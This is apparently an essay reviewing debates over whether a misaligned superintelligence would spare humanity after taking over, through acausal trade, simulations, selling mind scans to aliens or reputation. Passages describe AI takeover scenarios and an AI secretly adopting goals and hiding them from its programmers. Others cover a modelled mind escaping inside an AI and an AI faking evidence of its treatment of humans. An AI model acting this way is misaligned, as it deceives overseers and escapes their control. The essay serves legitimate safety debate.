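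The agenda's remedy is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, they could keep the same demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. An AI could also give its successor a "surrogate goal", something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. Anyone threatening the successor would then threaten the surrogate, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing the first AI valued.

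DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé worked out conditions under which each agent would choose such an arrangement for itself. Under their version, no agent does worse than it would by fully conceding to the other side. In the $10 game where both demand $6, each would get at least $4, as in Armstrong's proposal, but the players wouldn't have to agree on what was fair.

The difficulty is getting everyone to join. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three reasons an agent might opt out. Less harmful conflict may tempt the others to demand more, the agent's choice may affect how aggressive they think it is, and the agents may disagree about which arrangement to use. They can deal with the first problem by making the same demands whether or not the other side joins. But the 2024 results depend on each agent being able to verify precisely what the other would have done in different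 circumstances, which is the same check Clippy failed. Distant agents would have to make this check by prediction alone.

Surrogate goals may need less checking, since the other side might only have to confirm what the successor wants. The agenda treats this as an open question. It also warns that a surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. It adds that a developer could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, which nobody could give if a war between AIs had already killed the humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would close off these options, and has found them mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

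## Arguing the same questions without logical decision theory

Soares did much of the work on LDT, but he advises people who hope a distant bargain will save humanity to leave the theory out of their arguments. In 2022 he suggested they imagine a misaligned AI selling recordings of human minds to aliens it meets in space. He thought this version offered the same hope and raised the same doubts, with fewer chances to make mistakes.

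### Selling minds to nearby aliens

In this story, the AI scans people's brains when it kills them and stores the scans in case somebody wants them. It spreads through space until it reaches the territory of an alien civilisation. If the aliens feel sorry for humanity, they might give the AI some matter to turn into paperclips in return for the scans, and let the scanned people live in a small part of their territory. Soares thinks humans with an aligned AI might do the same for a species whose AI had wiped it out.

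Even a CDT agent would make this deal. The aliens can inspect the recordings and compensate the AI on delivery, so neither side has to predict the other. They can also find out what the AI wants and give it exactly that, whereas a benefactor in another quantum branch would have to guess. Soares also doubted that distant benefactors would devote many resources to us. Making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a universe that a paperclip maximiser already controls, and supporting happy civilisations takes the fewest where an aligned AI is in charge.

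The claim that aliens will buy us and treat us well is obviously a guess. There may be no aliens within reach, they may not be kind, and somebody else may offer the AI more. The same doubts apply to benefactors in other branches, but "acausal trade will save us" sounds like a result about rational agents. Soares thinks people overlook the doubts in that case because they are focused on the logic of the bargain.

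In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares added that the simpler version makes the buyers' motives clearer. People who say they would rescue a lost alien species rarely add "but only if it would have done the same for us", because they are acting out of kindness rather than keeping to a contract. If aliens also act on their own tastes, some may want humans for purposes that no human would choose. Soares advises people to expect "oblivion" after a misaligned AI takes over or, if they insist on imagining something else, to imagine being sold to aliens with strange plans.

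The AI might have to keep the recordings for a very long time. Matolcsi estimated that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would probably have reached Earth already. If they and the AI set out towards each other today at almost the speed of light, they would meet in 50 million years. But storing the recordings takes few resources, and Greenblatt thinks that running the recorded minds afterwards would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. Most of the effort would go into scanning people, which might be inconvenient for an AI that is short of time early on. Greenblatt also pointed out that the AI can copy a recording freely, so selling one to unpleasant aliens needn't stop kinder ones from buying another. Unfortunately, this also means that kinder aliens can't keep the recordings from unpleasant ones by buying them first.

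This hope is worse than the one it replaces, because everyone on Earth dies. Matolcsi, who would give a simulated AI ten planets for leaving people alive, would give only two if it killed them all and ran their minds on a computer. The simpler version also in effect assumes that benefactors the AI can't meet contribute nothing, though they may be far more numerous than its neighbours. Greenblatt guessed that evolved species might control 1% of all resources everywhere and spend a millionth of that on saving others. That would be a hundred-millionth of everything, which is much more than a few planets. Soares was willing to accept the 1% but doubted that these species would spend a millionth of their resources on saving aliens in general, as opposed to creatures more like themselves.

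### A billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky made an even plainer argument in 2024, in Twitter posts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. It answers people who say the solar system is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone.

Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures all the Sun's light. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole in the shell. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the hole would let through this fraction of the light:

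πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault could easily send a particular stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to. An AI that doesn't care about humans would likewise have no reason to give up even a tiny part of its income for them.

The size of the solar system matters little even if the AI wants to keep people alive, because it could do so in a much smaller one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

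Soares makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* An indifferent AI can get energy from both the Sun and the Earth's plants and animals, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect. It also has a reason to stop humans from building a second superintelligence, which might be a real rival.

Could humans buy the sunlight? Economists have known for two centuries that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

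However, this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on living in Sylvania, and it leaves out whether Freedonia would gain more by taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and people sent them to glue factories. Humans could pay for their sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light.

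### Plain refutations of technical arguments

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than just a few gigawatts. His simple answer is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. His more technical answer is that an AI's laziness may not last, because a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get what it wants is to build a successor that isn't lazy.

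Yudkowsky asks readers not to attack the technical answer with something even more technical. MIRI states the rule as "If there is a technical refutation it should simplify back into a nontechnical refutation." Yudkowsky compares people who ignore this to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who make their designs so complicated that they misunderstand at least one consequence.

The rule worked well in the dispute about simulated AIs, although in that case Yudkowsky's colleague Soares turned out to be wrong. He had argued in terms of entropy and bits of uncertainty. Matolcsi answered by counting the real and simulated takeovers among 100 civilisations, and Soares eventually withdrew his argument.

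Matolcsi's own offer can also be put in plain terms. Suppose that a rich relative of the stranger promises to pay Arnault $770 if he sends her the $77. Even if Arnault doesn't care about her, he should send the money if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the relative exists and will pay. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument, which he says is aimed only at the claim that the AI will spare us because the solar system is large. But anyone who wants to use the $77 comparison to dismiss every hope of a trade also has to address whether the relative exists and will pay.

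A plain argument can still be wrong. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their detailed game theory leads to the obvious first answer about humans, that a superintelligence won't keep its promises to them. But they reject the textbook answer about two superintelligences, that the two will betray each other in a single prisoner's dilemma, because of their work on programs that read each other's code. So the rule is a good way to catch mistakes in a complicated argument, but we can't use it to tell when a simple one has left out something important.

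### Talking about simulations

Matolcsi regards his plan for future humans to reward AIs as a kind of acausal trade, but he usually describes it as a set of simulations because "acausal thinking is hard" and he worries about getting it wrong.

The simulation version keeps the incentive and makes it understandable to an AI that follows CDT, but it misled many of Matolcsi's readers. He wanted to offer AIs something worth having, while these readers thought he wanted to run so many simulations that AIs would be fooled into acting against their own interests. The word "bamboozle" in his title probably reinforced that impression. Soares would have preferred to leave out the simulations and ask only whether the survivors would have enough resources to make the trade.

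Describing the trade in terms of simulations also raises problems that the trade itself may not have. If simulators create conscious people and then let an AI take over their world, the simulators owe those people something. Matolcsi proposed using actors or providing an afterlife. Greenblatt pointed out that the winners might be able to predict the AI's behaviour without creating anyone. Matolcsi thinks the language of trade is better in one respect, because it reminds people that saving the Earth in one world means giving up planets in another.

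### What to tell the public

These simplifications matter more when people use them in public warnings. Soares and Yudkowsky often say that misaligned AI will very probably kill everyone, including their listeners' children. Matolcsi complained that this leaves out the chance of a trade. He said that if they rejected his plan because future people would rather spend their resources on something else, they should admit that they could make the children safer by pledging a billionth of those resources but would prefer not to. He wanted people either to stop saying that the chance of AI killing literally everyone is above 80%, or to explain why his argument was wrong.

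Soares replied that he was often happy to mention that aliens might buy recordings of people's minds, but didn't want to do so every time. When people tell drivers to wear seat belts to reduce their chance of dying, he said, they don't add "unless it turns out that nobody can ever really die". He also thought it would be misleading to reassure people that they wouldn't really die because aliens might wake up somebody with the same genes and childhood in a simulation.

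The comparison works well for advice. A driver should wear a seat belt, and a government should be careful with AI, whether or not some exotic form of survival exists. The comparison works less well for probabilities. A successful trade would mean that not everyone dies, so when someone gives a 90% chance that everyone will die, listeners need to know whether the figure allows for such a trade.

Greenblatt made a related complaint about Soares's 2022 argument and Yudkowsky's sunlight argument. He thinks anyone who refutes a weak argument should acknowledge any stronger argument that sounds similar. Habryka defended both arguments because he thinks trade between worlds gives nobody a reason to worry less about alignment, but he agreed that Soares's essay would have been better if it had said this explicitly.

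Greenblatt and Habryka also disagreed about how to word a short, accurate warning. Greenblatt suggested saying that a takeover would probably kill billions of people. Habryka thought this made a takeover sound far too mild, because the world could replace a few billion people within decades but could never replace humanity's whole future. Greenblatt then added to his warning that humanity would lose control over its future. His revised version seems best, because it conveys the size of the loss and remains true even if the AI spares some people.

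### Reputation and other ordinary incentives

Some recent writers have looked for reasons for an AI to spare humans that don't require an unusual decision theory. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a greedy AI may choose not to take everything from humans even when it is strong enough to do so. If there are several AIs and humans can move between them, an AI that robs humans will lose them to a rival. If there is only one, it has what economists call an "encompassing interest" in what humans produce. Like a king who expects to collect taxes for many years, it gains more by letting its subjects prosper than by looting them once.

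This argument seems most convincing while AIs still need human work. Once an AI can make better use of the land and sunlight itself, humans are in the same position as the horses.

An AI might also spare its creators for the sake of its reputation. It doesn't know whom it will meet in space. Some aliens may be stronger, and some may have aligned AIs that dislike AIs that kill their makers. Killing humanity can't be undone, and a living humanity would be evidence that the AI can tolerate weaker neighbours. A CDT agent could care about this, because what aliens see will affect how they treat it.

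Humans can't supply this incentive by themselves. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains why with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player can do well by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, since this punishes betrayal. But if both know that the tenth round is the last, betrayal in that round goes unpunished. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that has just taken over is in its last round with humanity, as European powers were with some of the peoples they had signed treaties with. The East India Company, for example, helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal but soon took power there itself.

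Dealings with aliens would add more rounds to the game. A small incentive would also be enough, because sparing the Earth would take few of the AI's resources. On Matolcsi's higher estimate of what the AI would lose from a year's delay, a good reputation would only have to be worth a hundred-millionth of its resources.

The aliens would have to find out how the AI had treated us, though. It could kill everyone and invent the evidence, or keep people in miserable conditions and make them act happy for visitors. If aliens expect this, evidence of happy humans won't persuade them, and the AI gains nothing by producing it. Treating us well would also prove very little about the AI's character, since it gives up almost nothing to do so. And if superintelligences can read each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, they may not need reputations. An AI might still refuse to let a possibly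 stronger stranger read its mind, in which case its past behaviour would be useful evidence.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending aliens a radio message in advance. The message would ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise that humans would do the same for AIs that other species built. An AI that set out later could never overtake the message, so aliens in its path would at least know to ask how it had treated its creators. They might not care, and they would still have to check the AI's answer.

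*Plan E for AI Doom* proposes an approach that doesn't need the AI's cooperation, which avoids any question about what the AI would agree to. Humans would send out a record of who they were and what they cared about, hoping that at least one benevolent receiver somewhere could decode it. This would preserve only some of humanity's values and knowledge.

### AIs that don't think about aliens

All the schemes for influencing a misaligned AI depend on that AI thinking about aliens or simulators. Yudkowsky has suggested that the first powerful AI shouldn't think about them at all, unless people are extremely confident that it is aligned and robust.

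He worries that an AI may let a distant mind influence it simply by imagining that mind in enough detail. An AI that wonders what a paperclip maximiser in another galaxy would do might decide that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides this from its programmers. Or it might conclude that distant superintelligences are simulating so many AIs like itself that it is probably in a simulation, and start trying to please the superintelligences. A sufficiently detailed model of a hostile superintelligence could itself be one, running inside the AI and trying to escape. Detailed models of alien people might also be conscious, and the AI could make them suffer.

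Yudkowsky knows of no task for a first, limited AI that requires modeling distant agents or bargaining with them. Preventing it from doing so could still be difficult, since an intelligent AI will naturally wonder about such agents when it asks, for instance, why we see no aliens. AIs that can't model other minds in detail, or can't reason about logical decision theory, are in less danger.

The blackmail has the same weakness as Roko's basilisk, but an early AI could fall for it anyway, just as frightened people did. The simulations are harder to dismiss because they need neither a threat nor LDT. They work the same way as Matolcsi's offer, so anyone who expects an AI to respond to kind simulators should also worry about unkind ones.

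Paul Christiano found the idea of a simulated hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He also thought researchers should have especially strong evidence before raising concerns that others will dismiss as crazy, because if too many turn out to be baseless, people will stop listening to the strange-sounding ones that are real. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of an AI with enormous computing power whose goals keep it from using most of that power. Such an AI might contain a smaller mind without those limits. He agreed that he wouldn't start with this example when talking to sceptics.

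Commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* raised the issue again. One thought that an AI open to such offers would fall for so many of them that it could never take over the world. Another said that people would have to build this weakness into an AI deliberately, and that others would exploit it with horrible results. Matolcsi accepted that such an AI might eventually lose everything to other simulators, but hoped it would think of humanity's descendants first and spare the Earth before that happened.

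Yudkowsky's advice conflicts with some of the rescue plans. Matolcsi wrote his post partly so that a future AI would read it, and the proposed message to aliens is also meant to reach AIs through their training data. A developer who wanted an AI to ignore distant minds would have good reason to leave both out of that data. Yudkowsky is trying to keep an AI under control, while Matolcsi is thinking about one that has escaped, but developers have to choose the training data before they know which kind of AI they will get.
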